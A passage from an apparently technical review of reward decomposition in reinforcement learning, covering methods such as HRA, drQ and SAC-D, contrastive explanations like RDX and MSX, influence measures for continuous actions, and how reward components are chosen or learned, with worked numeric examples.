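In Simpkins and Isbell's example, a rabbit on a grid of 25 cells has to find food and avoid a wolf. There are 25³ = 15,625 ways to place the rabbit, the food and the wolf, but only 25² = 625 ways to place the rabbit and the food. An HRA component for food needs a table with 625 states. A drQ component for food has to predict what the rabbit will do next, which depends on where the wolf is, so in general it needs all 15,625 states.

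In van Seijen and colleagues' fruit-collection task, an agent on a 10 × 10 grid gathers five fruits spread over ten possible locations. HRA, with one component per location, clearly outperformed DQN with the same network. Removing the inputs that each component did not need improved HRA further, while DQN did worse with the trimmed network.

Ms. Pac-Man has around 10⁷⁷ possible inputs. HRA broke the game into close to 1,800 small forecasts of about a thousand states each, few enough to store in tables. The scores reported earlier came from games with a fixed start, but from random starting points HRA scored 23,770, against 15,375 for a human player and 2,251 for the best earlier program. It trained on about 150 million frames, compared with 800 million for A3C, a standard actor-critic method that van Seijen and colleagues ran for comparison. However, HRA had help from code that picked out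 the positions of the ghosts, fruit and pellets, and from designers who set the penalty for touching a ghost by hand. Separate object positions helped A3C little. From the fixed start, it scored 2,423 with them and 2,168 without them.

These successes did not depend on the rule that failed in CliffWorld. HRA's other variant, in which every component assumes random movement and the sum is exact, replaces the maximum in the target with an average over all n actions:

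r_c + γ (1/n) Σ Q_c(s′,a′)

In fruit collection this variant gave HRA its best results, and the small forecasts in Ms. Pac-Man also assumed random movement. (The final Ms. Pac-Man agent rescaled some values before adding them, so its total was no longer exact.)

At the fork, the random-policy values are 5 for parcels and 4.5 for letters. Their total, 9.5, is below the sure job's 14, so the robot correctly takes the sure job. If the parcel job's reward were 16, the fork would be the better choice, but its random-policy value would be 8 + 4.5 = 12.5 and the robot would still take the sure job. In both cases, the components are accurate for a robot that chooses at random at the fork, so they don't show what this robot would deliver there.

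Laroche and colleagues compared all three kinds of target in Pac-Boy, which has 75 places for fruit and two ghosts. A revised version of *Multi-Advisor Reinforcement Learning* (2017) calls HRA's usual rule egocentric, the random one agnostic and drQ's empathic. With γ = 0.4, HRA's usual rule scored highest of all the methods they tried, including two deep Q-networks. With γ = 0.9, it scored very badly, while drQ's rule came close to the best score.

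They then added random noise to the rewards. A short horizon now hurt performance, because the discounted value of a distant fruit was lost in the noise. drQ's rule at γ = 0.9 beat HRA's at γ = 0.4 even when the noise in drQ's rewards had ten times the standard deviation. drQ won even though each component received only Pac-Boy's position and that of one fruit or ghost, so the equivalence with Q-learning no longer held. The ghost components could not predict where Pac-Boy would go next, which made the agent overcautious near ghosts.

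### Agents with continuous actions

drQ compares the totals of all available actions. A robot that sets the force at each joint has infinitely many actions, so developers usually train an actor-critic agent instead. MacGlashan and colleagues give a recipe for adding components to such agents. The critic gets one output per component. Each output learns by the algorithm's ordinary rule, with the component's reward in place of the total. The program then adds up the outputs, with their weights, to train the actor.

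They applied this recipe to soft actor-critic (SAC), whose actor gives a probability distribution over actions. Its bonus for varied actions, called the entropy bonus, stops the actor from settling on one action too early. One update of their version, SAC-D, works as follows:

1. The program draws a batch of stored steps, each with a state, an action, a reward vector and the next state.
2. It samples a next action a′ from the current actor. Every component uses this same action.
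3. It appends the entropy bonus to the reward vector as one more component, −γα log π(a′|s′). The less likely a′ was, the larger the bonus, and α sets its overall size. (The printed algorithm lacks the minus sign, though the formula for SAC in the same paper has it.)
4. Two critic networks, in slowly updated copies, forecast every component for a′. The program keeps all the forecasts from the network with the lower weighted total.
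5. The target for each component is its reward plus its discounted forecast. Both critics move towards these targets.
6. The actor shifts towards actions with a higher weighted total.

In step 4, SAC-D keeps all the component estimates from whichever critic network has the lower total, a correction that MacGlashan and colleagues found essential. Training an actor to maximize a critic's estimates favors actions the critic overestimates. SAC counteracts this by using two critics and taking the lower estimate. Suppose one network's estimates are 9 for delivery and −4 for collisions, a total of 5, and the other's are 7 and −1, a total of 6. SAC-D keeps 9 and −4. Taking the minimum for each component separately would give 7 and −4, which add up to 3, lower than either network's total. HRA makes the opposite mistake by adding up separate maximums.

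The other addition, conflict-averse gradient descent (CAGrad), addresses conflicts between components during training. The components share most of the critic's network, so a change that reduces the error in one component's forecast can increase it in another's, and a component with very large errors can dominate every update. CAGrad reweights the components' contributions at each step to improve the worst-off component as much as possible.

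MacGlashan and colleagues compared the variants with plain SAC on their eight control tasks, which include landing a spacecraft and making two-legged and four-legged robots walk. They ran ten trials per task and kept the SAC settings others had published. The naive version did significantly worse than SAC overall. SAC-D with both additions scored slightly better than SAC on average, with a wider spread, and did much better at making a two-legged robot walk over obstacles.

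Without CAGrad, SAC-D matched SAC or came close on most tasks but failed badly on Ant, a four-legged robot. Ant episodes rarely end early, so the critic has few examples of an ending to learn from. When an episode does end early, all future progress, control costs and bonuses for staying healthy disappear at once. The lost progress and saved costs partly cancel in the total, but each separate component has to predict its own change in full, and the resulting errors destabilised training. In a version of Ant that never ended early, SAC-D came much closer to SAC.

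The additions slow training. On the obstacle walk, SAC ran 174 training steps per second, SAC-D ran 142, and SAC-D with CAGrad ran 26. MacGlashan and colleagues suggest that a faster solver for CAGrad's inner calculation might recover some of the lost speed.

The eight-task comparison measured how much reward the agents earned, not how accurate their components were. MacGlashan and colleagues compared forecasts with actual returns for the simulated spacecraft, and most matched well. In their analysis, CAGrad gave the least weight to the components with the largest errors. This kept training stable but could make the worst forecasts improve slowly.

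SAC-D's components also describe an agent that acts partly at random, because step 2 samples from the actor's distribution. MacGlashan and colleagues switched this randomness off in the evaluation runs by using the middle of the distribution. The values therefore have a milder form of SARSA's problem, and the entropy component predicts a bonus that isn't part of the task.

More recent work uses separate critic outputs mainly to improve performance. *Scalable Multi-Objective Robot Reinforcement Learning through Gradient Conflict Resolution* (2025) trains robots with one critic output per reward component and calculates separately how each component would change the actor. If two changes conflict, it removes the conflicting part from the one with lower priority. The critic predicts how much reward each component will yield from a given state, but not for each possible action, so its predictions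 alone can't explain why the robot chose one action over another. The priorities also complicate an explanation, because the actor no longer simply follows the sum of the components.

*Explicit Critic Guidance for Aligning Diffusion Models* (2026) trained an image generator with three rewards, including a score for how well the picture matches its description. A critic with a separate output for each reward gave better results on all three than a critic with a single output. Splitting the critic can therefore help training even when nobody intends to read the separate forecasts, but higher rewards do not show that those forecasts are accurate.

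## Explaining a choice with component values

Someone who asks why the delivery robot took the long route can look at how large each component value is, how much it differs between the two routes, and whether it changed the choice. A different component may stand out on each measure. The largest value on the long route is delivery, at 7.29 points, but the short route would earn 9, so delivery counts against the long route. The largest difference is in collisions, where the long route is 4 points better. Comparing the totals without a component shows whether it changed the choice. Without collisions, the short route wins by 8 to 4.58, but the long route still wins if only delivery or only energy is left out. Collisions therefore decide the choice, even though their value on the long route is 0.

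### Reward difference explanations

The reward difference explanation (RDX) that Erwig and colleagues introduced subtracts the component values of one action from those of another in the same state:

Δ_c(s,a₁,a₂) = Q_c(s,a₁) − Q_c(s,a₂)

If the components have weights, each difference is multiplied by its weight. For the delivery robot, subtracting the short route's values from the long route's gives −1.71 for delivery, −1.71 for energy and +4.00 for collisions. A positive number is a reason for the first action, here the long route, and a negative number is a reason against it. The numbers always add up to the difference between the two actions' total values.

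Subtracting removes whatever the two actions have in common. If both routes also earned the robot 100 points for something unrelated, that component would be much larger than the others in a chart of values, but its RDX entry would be 0.

In the fruit game, a chart of the component values showed why the agent preferred moving right to moving down. Moving right had a higher expected reward from almost every fruit and a lower risk of lightning. But the chart didn't make clear why moving right was better than moving up. The RDX showed that moving up was better on four components, by 0.20 in total, and that the three largest advantages of moving right outweighed this, adding up to 0.22.

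### Minimal sufficient explanations

An RDX has one entry per component, which is a lot to take in when there are dozens. The minimal sufficient explanation (MSX) keeps only the entries that settle the comparison. It has two halves, which Juozapaitis and colleagues define as follows. First add up the sizes of all the disadvantages:

d = Σ |Δ_c|, over the components with Δ_c < 0

The positive half, MSX⁺, is the smallest set of components whose advantages add up to more than d. Next, add up the advantages in MSX⁺ except the smallest:

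v = Σ Δ_c − min Δ_c, over the components in MSX⁺

The negative half, MSX⁻, is the smallest set of components whose disadvantages add up to more than v.

Suppose a self-driving car prefers the motorway to a country road. The RDX is +5 for safety, +3 for speed, +1 for comfort, −5.5 for fuel and −0.5 for wear on the tyres. The program finds the MSX like this:

1. The disadvantages add up to d = 5.5 + 0.5 = 6.
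2. It takes the advantages in order of size until they exceed 6. Safety gives 5, which is too little, and adding speed gives 8. MSX⁺ is safety and speed.
3. It removes the smaller of the two, speed, which leaves v = 5.
4. It takes the disadvantages in order of size until they exceed 5. Fuel alone gives 5.5, so MSX⁻ is fuel.

In words, the motorway is safer and faster, and together these outweigh the extra fuel. The explanation leaves out comfort and wear. Taking the largest entries first always gives a smallest set, because no other set of the same size has a larger sum. No other pair works here, since safety and comfort add up to exactly 6 and the sum has to be greater than 6. The negative half shows why the positive half can't be shorter. Without speed, the extra fuel would outweigh safety, and without safety, it would outweigh speed by even more.

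Erwig and colleagues had defined only the positive half of the MSX. They computed its size for every pair of actions in the fruit game under an optimal policy. With nine components, the size could have ranged from 0 to 8, but one component was enough in the vast majority of cases. This result is encouraging, but it comes from one small game and counts every pair of actions. People are more likely to ask about close choices such as right versus up, where the MSX needed three components.

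One half of the explanation can be longer than the other. Erwig and Kumar (2021), in *Explainable dynamic programming*, apply the same idea to ordinary optimisation programs and call the halves the minimal dominating set and the minimal forcing set. In one example, a friend-finding program compares interests in ten categories and rates Bob a better match than Alice. Bob's advantages are 7, 4, 2, 1 and 1, and Alice's are 5, 4, 1, 1 and 1. Bob's three largest add up to 13, which is enough to outweigh Alice's total of 12. To show that all three are necessary, the explanation has to include enough of Alice's advantages to exceed Bob's two largest, which add up to 11. Her four largest only equal 11, so all five are needed, and the full explanation uses eight of the ten categories.

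The MSX also works for some agents whose value isn't a weighted sum. In *Contrastive Explanations for Reinforcement Learning via Embedded Self Predictions*, Lin, Lam and Fern (2020) trained agents that forecast named features of the future, such as a spacecraft's change in velocity, and used a second network to compute the Q-value from those forecasts. They divided the difference in Q-value between two actions among the features using integrated gradients. This method follows a straight line from one action's forecasts to the other's and averages how steeply the Q-value changes with each feature along the way. A feature's share is the difference between its two forecasts multiplied by this average slope.

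For example, suppose the second network computes the warehouse's score by multiplying the number of parcels delivered by the share that arrive intact. One plan delivers 10 parcels with 80% intact and scores 8, while another delivers 6 with 90% intact and scores 5.4. Between the two plans, the score's average slope is 0.85 for parcels and 8 for the intact share. The first plan gains 4 × 0.85 = 3.4 from extra parcels and loses 0.1 × 8 = 0.8 from extra damage, which accounts for the whole difference of 2.6. The program can then compute an MSX from the 3.4 and the −0.8 as before.

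### Where a short explanation misleads

If two actions have equal totals, the advantages can't exceed the disadvantages, so no MSX exists. When the totals are nearly equal, the choice makes little difference to the agent's reward, but the MSX tends to be long. If the motorway's fuel disadvantage were 8.4 points instead of 5.5, its total would still be higher, but only by 0.1, and the MSX would have to include all three advantages.

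Components can also tie. Suppose moving right has an advantage of 0.1 for each of twenty fruits and a single disadvantage of 0.95. Any ten of the fruits are enough to outweigh the disadvantage, and there are 184,756 such sets of ten. Juozapaitis and colleagues prefer the set with the largest sum and break remaining ties alphabetically. A reader might well conclude, wrongly, that the ten unnamed fruits mattered less.

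When one action is at least as good as the other on every component, d is 0. Juozapaitis and colleagues state that both halves of the MSX are then empty, but their formula doesn't quite give this result, because the empty set has a sum of 0, which is not greater than 0. A program has to treat this case separately. It should tell the user that the action has no disadvantages, because an empty chart could look as if the agent had no reason for its choice.

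Many small disadvantages cause a more serious problem. Suppose the motorway is 6 points better on safety and 0.45 worse on each of twelve other components, so the total disadvantage d is 5.4. Safety alone outweighs this, so MSX⁺ has one member. Removing it leaves v = 0, which any one disadvantage exceeds. The MSX therefore shows an advantage of 6 against a disadvantage of 0.45. The decision looks easy, although the true margin is only 0.6. The MSX lists only one disadvantage whenever one advantage is sufficient, as it usually was in the fruit game. Showing d beside the MSX would prevent the misreading.

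The MSX can also leave out a large reason because it isn't needed. If the motorway is better by 5 on safety and 4.9 on speed, and worse by 4 on fuel, safety alone outweighs fuel, so the MSX omits speed. But speed alone also outweighs fuel, so if a developer removed the safety component from the totals, the car would still choose the motorway. Juozapaitis and colleagues describe the negative half as showing that all the reasons in MSX⁺ are necessary, which is true only if the advantages outside MSX⁺ are ignored.

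The full RDX shows whether a single component decided the choice. Leaving out a component reverses the preference only if its advantage is larger than the gap between the totals. For the delivery robot, the 4-point advantage on collisions is larger than the gap of 0.58, so collisions decided the choice. For the car, the gap is 5.9, so neither safety nor speed decided the choice on its own.

### Choosing the comparison action

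An RDX or MSX explains why the agent preferred one action to another, so the explanation depends on which alternative someone picks for comparison. Philosophers call what happened the fact and the alternative the foil. *BXRL* (2026) points out that the same fact has different explanations for different foils.

Lin and colleagues give a clear example from Lunar Lander, a game in which the agent lands a spacecraft by firing one of three engines or none. The craft was falling fast and rotating clockwise, and the agent fired the main engine. The positive half of the MSX was different for each alternative:

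| Alternative | Preference for main engine | Features in the MSX |
|---|---|---|
| Left engine | Strong | Safe landing |
| No engine | Strong | Velocity |
| Right engine | Slight | Distance to the goal, right leg landing in the goal |

All three answers make sense, and none would be a good substitute for the others. Firing the left engine would speed up the rotation and put the landing at risk. Firing no engine would not slow the fast descent. Firing the right engine would slow and straighten the craft, but would push it further to the left.

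An explanation can compare the agent's chosen action with its second choice by default. Amitai, Septon and Amir (2023), in *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes*, used the second choice for a simulated motorway driver because it is the most likely alternative and, they argue, often the most informative for people without expertise. Their program forces the car to take its second-best action, lets it drive normally for seven more steps, and shows the result next to what the car actually did. It can also show the component values for both actions. Instead of the second-best action, the program could use the worst one or one the user selects.

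An agent's second choice can be a poor comparison when it is nearly the same as the first. In Lunar Lander, the second choice was to fire the right engine, and Lin and colleagues call the reasons for the slight preference over it "more arbitrary" than the others. Similarly, an agent that can steer by 10 or 11 degrees would often have to explain why it chose one angle over the other.

The components can determine which alternatives to compare. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* (2023) compares a robot's chosen action with the highest-scoring action for each component. For the delivery robot, the short route is one such alternative because it scores highest on both delivery and energy. With K components there are at most K alternatives, however many actions the robot has.

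Erwig and Kumar try to anticipate the user's question. People expect a route planner to recommend the shortest route, so they may be surprised when it recommends a longer one because of traffic or weather. The planner therefore runs a second time, ranking routes by distance alone, and explains the difference if the result doesn't match its recommendation. In their example, where lower scores are better, the recommended route scores 20 for distance and 30 in total, and the shortest route scores 17 and 31. The explanation lists only that the recommended route scores 6 lower on traffic. To use this method, the designer must know which component people will have in mind.

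The best foil, or alternative to compare with the agent's choice, is often the action the user expected, but a program can't determine that expectation from the component values. *Explainable Reinforcement Learning for Broad-XAI* (2021), a survey, notes that existing methods assume there is only one foil or that the user knows which one to ask about. It found no method for predicting the user's foil in agents that learn Q-values.

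Separate comparisons are also hard to piece together. RDXs add up: the RDX of A over B plus the RDX of B over C is the RDX of A over C. MSXs don't, as this invented example shows:

| Comparison | Safety | Speed | Comfort | Fuel | MSX⁺ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | +4 | −3 | +2 | −0.5 | Safety |
| B over C | −3 | +4 | +2 | −0.5 | Speed |
| A over C | +1 | +1 | +4 | −1 | Comfort |

A beats C mainly because of comfort, which appears in neither of the first two explanations. Someone who had seen only those two would expect the reasons to be safety and speed.

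When there are few actions and components, it may be better to show all the values. In the user study reported in *(When) Are Contrastive Explanations of Reinforcement Learning Helpful?* (2022), people often preferred complete explanations to contrastive ones, and complete explanations of reasonable size were never worse. The delivery robot's three components and two routes fit in a small table. But Lin and colleagues also trained an agent for a strategy game with thousands of actions, and a table of all its values would be too long to read.

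### Explaining a choice against every alternative

In an older method, the explanation compares the recommended action with all the others at once, so no one has to choose a foil. Khan, Poupart and Black (2009) describe it in *Minimal Sufficient Explanations for Factored Markov Decision Processes*. Their programs plan with known probabilities instead of learning. They split an action's value into terms, each the expected number of times a situation will occur multiplied by its reward. One explanation recommends a pair of computer science courses because it will probably lead to six completed courses by the final term "about 0.86 times", and no other action has a higher figure.

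An explanation is sufficient if its terms prove that the action is the best one even when every omitted term is given its lowest possible reward. Suppose a course plan is worth 10, with 6 for one degree requirement and 4 for another, and the lowest reward for each is 0. The first term is enough if the next-best plan is worth 5, but the explanation needs both terms if that plan is worth 7.

Khan and colleagues tested this on two problems. In course advising, which had four terms, one term was sufficient in 134 cases and two in the other 48. The second problem, a system that prompts people with dementia while they wash their hands, had 19 terms, and explanations for 382 random starting states used between two and six of them. As with the MSX, explanations of close decisions tended to need more terms. In the handwashing problem, the second-best action was worth on average 51% as much as the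 best when two terms were sufficient, and 69% when six were necessary.

This standard is stricter than the MSX's in two ways. Erwig and colleagues point out that an action may beat different alternatives for unrelated reasons, and that the explanation then has to include all of those reasons. In the Lunar Lander example, it would have to cover landing, velocity, distance and the right leg. Juozapaitis and colleagues object to the worst-case assumption. If the agent forecasts a fuel cost of 5.5, an explanation of its choice should use 5.5, not the highest possible cost.

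The stricter standard explains why the agent chose this action over all the others, which the MSX does not. But people also want specific comparisons. Khan and colleagues showed explanations to 37 students, who understood them without further information in 65 of 111 cases. Many of the students who wanted more asked for the same figures for other courses. They kept asking why one choice was better than another, especially when they had preferred a different one. The researchers then extended the program to show the same terms for the student's own choice.

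### Influence on continuous actions

With continuous actions, such as the force at a robot's joint, the nearest alternatives are almost identical to the chosen one. MacGlashan and colleagues therefore measure a component's *influence*, which is how much the action would change if that component were left out. The user doesn't have to pick a comparison action.

Ideally, a developer would train one agent on the full reward and another on the reward without component i, and measure the distance between their actions in state s:

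I*_i(s) = ‖π*(s) − π*_¬i(s)‖

Here π* is the best policy for the full reward and π*_¬i is the best policy without component i. This would require training an extra agent for every component, so MacGlashan and colleagues make two approximations. The first keeps the trained agent's component values and leaves one out of the total:

I_i(s) = ‖argmax_a Q(s,a) − argmax_a Q_¬i(s,a)‖

The values still describe the old policy after any change of weights, so this one-step version ignores the component for only one decision.

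The one-step version still has to search for the best action twice. The second approximation replaces each search with a small step of size λ from the chosen action ā in the direction that raises the total fastest. Both steps start from ā, so it cancels, which leaves the difference between two slopes:

I_i(s) = λ ‖∇Q(s,ā) − ∇Q_¬i(s,ā)‖

The two totals differ only by the weighted component w_i Q_i, so this equals λ‖w_i ∇Q_i(s,ā)‖. A component's influence is therefore how steeply its own values change around the chosen action. To compare components, MacGlashan and colleagues divide each one's influence by the sum over all components and call this *fractional influence*. Developers can plot these shares over time or average them over many decisions, which is harder to do with an MSX.

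MacGlashan and colleagues illustrate influence with three components and a two-dimensional action. The third component has large values, but they are nearly the same for every action, so leaving it out hardly changes the agent's choice. The first component also has low influence, because its values peak at a different action from the second component's and the second outweighs it. Removing the first component therefore changes the action little, while removing the second moves the action towards the first component's peak.

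A robot choosing its speed, a, shows the same pattern in one dimension. Suppose the value for safety is −4(a − 2)², which is highest at speed 2, and the value for progress is −(a − 7)², which is highest at speed 7. The value for delivery is 100 at any speed. The total of the three is highest at speed 3.

| Component left out | Best speed | One-step influence | Component's slope at speed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
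| Safety | 7 | 4 | −8 |
| Progress | 2 | 1 | +8 |
| Delivery | 3 | 0 | 0 |

The one-step version ranks safety well above progress, as expected. The gradient version gives them equal influence because their slopes are the same size. The components' slopes must cancel at the peak of the total, so if only two components have any slope, each has a fractional influence of exactly one half. With more components, none can have more than half.

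In MacGlashan and colleagues' illustration, the action is only near the peak, so the slopes don't cancel. But the result then depends on the action's position. Safety's share is 86% at speed 5 and 31% at speed 2.5, on the other side of the peak, although safety and progress are valued the same way at both speeds. The limit of one half also doesn't apply if the best action is at the end of the available range, such as a motor at full power. Fractional influence is therefore a rough guide to which components pull hardest at the current action, but a poor measure of how far the action would move without them.

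The gradient version can also miss the main reason for a choice. Suppose a car can pass an obstacle by steering 30 degrees to the left or 30 degrees to the right. The right side is quicker, but a pedestrian is there, so the car steers left. Small changes to its steering don't affect the risk of a collision, so the collision component has a slope of 0 and the gradient version measures its influence as 0. Yet without that component the car would have steered right, a change of 60 degrees. The one-step version would detect this if it searched the whole range of steering angles.

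## Choosing and naming the components

The explanations above took the list of reward components as given, but someone has to choose it, and different choices can lead to different explanations of the same behavior.

### One reward, many decompositions

Suppose a self-driving car brakes for a pedestrian, and its reward has two components:

| Action | Safety | Speed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −1 | 4 | 3 |
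| Drive on | −6 | 7 | 1 |
| Difference | +5 | −3 | +2 |

The car brakes because this is safer, although it is slower. Now suppose the program adds 8 points to speed and subtracts 8 from safety whenever the car brakes for a pedestrian. The total reward stays the same at every step, so the same behaviour is optimal. If the car brakes only once, the values become:

| Action | Safety | Speed | Total |
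|---|---|---|---|
| Brake | −9 | 12 | 3 |
| Drive on | −6 | 7 | 1 |
| Difference | −3 | +5 | +2 |

The car still brakes and the totals are the same, but according to the new explanation, braking is faster and less safe.

The program can add any function of the state and action, f(s,a), to one component's reward and subtract it from another's without changing the sum. The two component values then move in opposite directions by F(s,a), the discounted total of f under the agent's policy. The RDX changes unless F is the same for both actions being compared, as it would be for an extra point per step in a task of fixed length. With HRA's rule, even the agent's behaviour may change, because HRA takes the maximum of each component separately.

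Grimm and Singh (2019), in *Learning Independently-Obtainable Reward Functions*, write that every task has an "endless array" of decompositions, many of them uninteresting. A program could split the reward equally among the components or give all of it to one. Even the split by size that Fatemi and Tavakoli describe has a second version, in which a reward of 50 contributes 1 to the small-reward component, 9 to the medium-reward component and 40 to the large-reward component.

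All these decompositions have the correct sum, so the sum cannot be used to choose between them. A component gets its meaning from the events that trigger its reward. Anyone who read the car's log would see that "speed" gave 8 points when the car slowed down, and would conclude that the name was wrong.

Other cases are a matter of judgement. OpenAI's Dota 2 reward includes a penalty of 0.6 for a kill, which partly offsets the gold that a kill brings. A designer could reasonably put this penalty in a kill component, which would make killing look like a disadvantage, or subtract it from the gold component, which would make gold look less important.

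### What grouping does

Even when every name is accurate, the designer has to decide how finely to divide the reward. Suppose a delivery robot takes the ramp instead of the lift, and the RDX is +5 for time, −5 for battery and +1 for noise. If the designer merges time and battery into "efficiency", the merged difference is zero, and the explanation is that the ramp is quieter and efficiency made no difference. But the choice depends heavily on battery use, because the lift would have the higher total if the weight on battery use rose by more than 20%.

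Splitting a component has the opposite effect. Suppose a car's chosen route is better by 10 on safety and 2 on comfort, and worse by 7.5 on fuel. Safety alone outweighs fuel, so the MSX consists of safety and fuel. Now suppose the designer splits safety into ten components, one for each kind of hazard, each with an advantage of 1. Comfort is now the largest single advantage, so it enters the MSX first, and six of the ten hazards must be added to it before the total exceeds 7.5. With fuel, the MSX now has eight entries instead of two. Comfort has gone from being left out to being listed first, although the car and its forecasts are the same.

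A program can add up fine components to get coarse ones but cannot recover the fine ones from a coarse one, which is a reason to record the reward in fine detail and group the components only when showing them to someone. However, finer components give the agent more to learn, because it needs a separate forecast for each. MacGlashan and colleagues' work with a four-legged robot showed that the parts can be harder to learn than their total.

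### What makes a good grouping

Researchers have proposed several criteria, which sometimes conflict. The most obvious is that the components should be meaningful to users. Septon, Huber and colleagues (2022), in *Integrating Policy Summaries with Reward Decomposition for Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents*, suggest that the method's usefulness may depend on how far a reward can be split into such components. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* applies a similar standard to robots. It rules out explanations in terms of joint positions, which people usually can't observe, and uses properties such as colour and shape instead.

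Another criterion is that components should not overlap, but researchers define overlap differently. For Grimm and Singh, two components are separate if an agent pursuing one does not collect reward from the other. Lin, Yang and colleagues (2020), in *RD2*, ask that each component depend on information that the others don't use, and on as little information as possible. Lu, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Causal State Distillation for Explainable Reinforcement Learning*, ask that the parts of the state behind each component be sufficient to predict its reward, contain nothing superfluous, and reveal little about the other components.

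A grouping can be easy to understand and still fail Grimm and Singh's test for overlap. Every delivery uses energy, so a robot that pursues deliveries also collects energy penalties. "Delivery" and "energy" are still good components for an explanation because the reader wants to know how the agent trades one against the other. The test is more useful for discovering components than for judging those a person has written.

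The example with ten hazards suggests that components should also have a similar level of detail. If one bar represents all of safety and another represents wear on the left front tyre, the reader can't sensibly compare their sizes.

Good components also let the reader act on the explanation. Lu and colleagues complain that component values have limited "actionable value" because they don't show which part of the state produced them. A developer who sees a large collision component knows which penalty to examine, but not which object the network has misjudged. Components are most useful to developers when each one corresponds to a weight or a few lines of code they can change. A passenger, who can't change the code, might prefer components that help them choose between routes.

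### A robot that sorts by colour and shape

Most robot tasks reward only success or failure, which leaves nothing to decompose. *A Closer Look at Reward Decomposition for High-Level Robotic Explanations* therefore uses tasks with rewards for visible properties. In one, a simulated robot arm with a suction cup has to pick up cubes in rainbow order, from purple to red, from a table of randomly coloured cubes and bowls. A cube earns 1 point for shape and a bowl earns 0. The points for colour rise in equal steps from 0 for red to 1 for purple.

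Each action is a pixel in an overhead image of the table. The arm reaches for that spot and tries to lift whatever is there. The researchers preferred whole grasps to small movements because "move left" explains little when several objects lie to the left. Each component has its own network, trained by drQ's rule, which gives every pixel a value. The arm chooses the pixel with the highest total across the components.

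In one scene, the best pixel for colour was on a purple bowl and the best for shape was on a green cube. The robot picked a blue cube. The RDXs showed that the bowl had the wrong shape and the green cube had a less desirable colour. Over ten runs, the robot made the best available choice 90.93% of the time, compared with 87.64% for ordinary Q-learning.

The names worked less well in another example, which the researchers gave to ChatGPT so that it could answer questions about the robot:

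| Pixel | Colour | Shape | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chosen (blue cube) | 0.557 | 0.516 | 1.073 |
| A (blue cube) | 0.577 | 0.426 | 1.003 |
| B (red cube) | 0.017 | 0.745 | 0.762 |

When asked why the robot preferred the chosen pixel to B, ChatGPT answered that the chosen pixel's better colour outweighed its lower shape value. This matches the numbers, but all three objects are cubes and earn the same point for shape, so the differences in shape value must come from something else, such as the chance that the grasp fails, the value of later grasps, or errors in the network. "Successful grasps of cubes" would have been a more accurate name than "shape".

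The text given to ChatGPT also contained two wrong differences. It listed the chosen pixel as 0.09 worse than A on shape, when it was 0.09 better, and as 0.279 worse than B, when it was 0.229 worse. The first error made the robot seem to have chosen a pixel that was worse than A on both components. A program could have caught both errors by checking that each set of differences added up to the difference in totals.

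In the second task, a simulated drone looks for a landing spot and earns separate rewards for a flat surface and for any colour except grey. The researchers suggest that components for weight or for the sound an object makes when struck could be added in the same way. But they assume that the task's reward contains such parts. The more recent survey *Explainable AI for Next-Generation Wireless Physical Layer* makes the same assumption, describing rewards as often "naturally decomposable".

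Designers can also leave out something important. Septon and colleagues trained simulated cars with three components, for changing lanes, speeding up and driving in the right-most lane. A crash carried a 3-point penalty and ended the episode, but there was no crash component. Since a car earns no rewards after a crash, danger would appear in their charts as lower values for the three components. A low bar for speeding up could mean that the car had little chance to accelerate, or that it was likely to crash.

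### Components learned from the total

In an Atari game, an agent receives only the score as its reward. Several researchers have tried to recover the reward components from the score alone, which requires a rule for choosing one decomposition over the others.

#### Rewards that an agent can collect separately

Grimm and Singh train a network to divide each reward among a fixed number of components. Write U_i^j for the expected discounted reward from component i when the agent follows the best policy for component j. Leaving out the weights on the terms, the network maximises

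J = Σ_i U_i^i − Σ_{i≠j} U_i^j

The first sum is high when an agent can earn some reward from each component by pursuing it, and the second is low when doing so earns the agent little from the other components.

Suppose a robot has time to fetch only one of two parcels, each worth 10 points. If each parcel has its own component, an agent pursuing either component collects 10 points from it and none from the other, so J is 20 − 0 = 20. If each component contains half the reward for both parcels, the agent collects 5 points from each component, so J is 10 − 10 = 0. The objective therefore favours one component per parcel.

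The method worked as intended on a 5 × 5 grid with a reward in each corner. With two components, it divided the grid into halves, and with four, it gave each corner its own component. A person could easily name these components. But some training runs failed and put all four corners into one component. Grimm and Singh produced four decompositions for each experiment and kept the one with the highest score.

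They also tested the method on the Atari games Assault, Pacman and Seaquest. It assigned almost every reward to one component instead of splitting it among several, but the components mostly corresponded to different regions of the screen. A person could call one "rewards earned on the left", but this wouldn't explain what the agent was trying to do there.

The method has two further limitations. It has to restart the game repeatedly from the same state, which isn't possible in many real tasks. It also gives each component a positive share of the total reward, so every component has the same sign as the total. If a robot gains 5 points and loses 5 in the same step, the total and every component are 0, and the method can't reveal the conflict between the gain and the loss.

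#### Returns with different best actions

*Distributional Reward Decomposition for Reinforcement Learning* (Lin, Zhao and colleagues, 2019) removed the need to restart the game. Its network predicts a probability distribution for each component's future reward and combines these into a distribution for the total, treating the components as independent. Training minimises the error in the total, minus a small bonus for disentanglement. The bonus measures how much the predicted totals differ between the best actions for each component.

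With two or three components, this method learned faster than Rainbow, a strong version of DQN, on six Atari games. In Seaquest, the player controls a submarine that shoots sharks, rescues divers and has to surface for oxygen. One of the two learned components rose when the submarine neared the surface, and the other when it shot sharks. When the researchers used only the first component to control the submarine, it stayed near the surface, and when they used only the second, it attacked sharks and soon ran out of oxygen.

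The second component is easy to name, but the first is less clear. Lin, Zhao and colleagues associate it with rescuing divers and refilling oxygen in one place, with oxygen alone in another, and with survival and rescuing divers in a third. These are different reasons for surfacing, and anyone writing an explanation would have to choose between them.

They also describe the individual rewards behind the components as "arbitrary", because only the total is observed. As with the values in a team of agents, moving a constant from one component's forecasts to the other's would change neither part of the training objective, as long as both stayed within the network's permitted range. The size of a single component's value therefore means little, although such a shift would cancel out in an RDX.

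#### Rewards that depend on different information

In RD², Lin, Yang and colleagues learn the components of the immediate reward directly. The training objective has three parts:

- The components must add up to the observed reward.
- Each component should use as little information about the state as possible.
- Each component should use information that the others don't.

In their test problem, the agent gains 2 points for finding a treasure and loses 2 for running into a monster. The network saw only the total, along with the positions of the agent, treasure and monster. It still separated the two rewards almost correctly:

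| Event | Total reward | Predicted treasure component | Predicted monster component |
|---|---|---|---|
| Treasure only | 2 | 1.85 | 0.13 |
| Monster only | −2 | −0.14 | −1.86 |
| Neither | 0 | 0.11 | −0.15 |
| Both | 0 | 1.92 | −1.84 |

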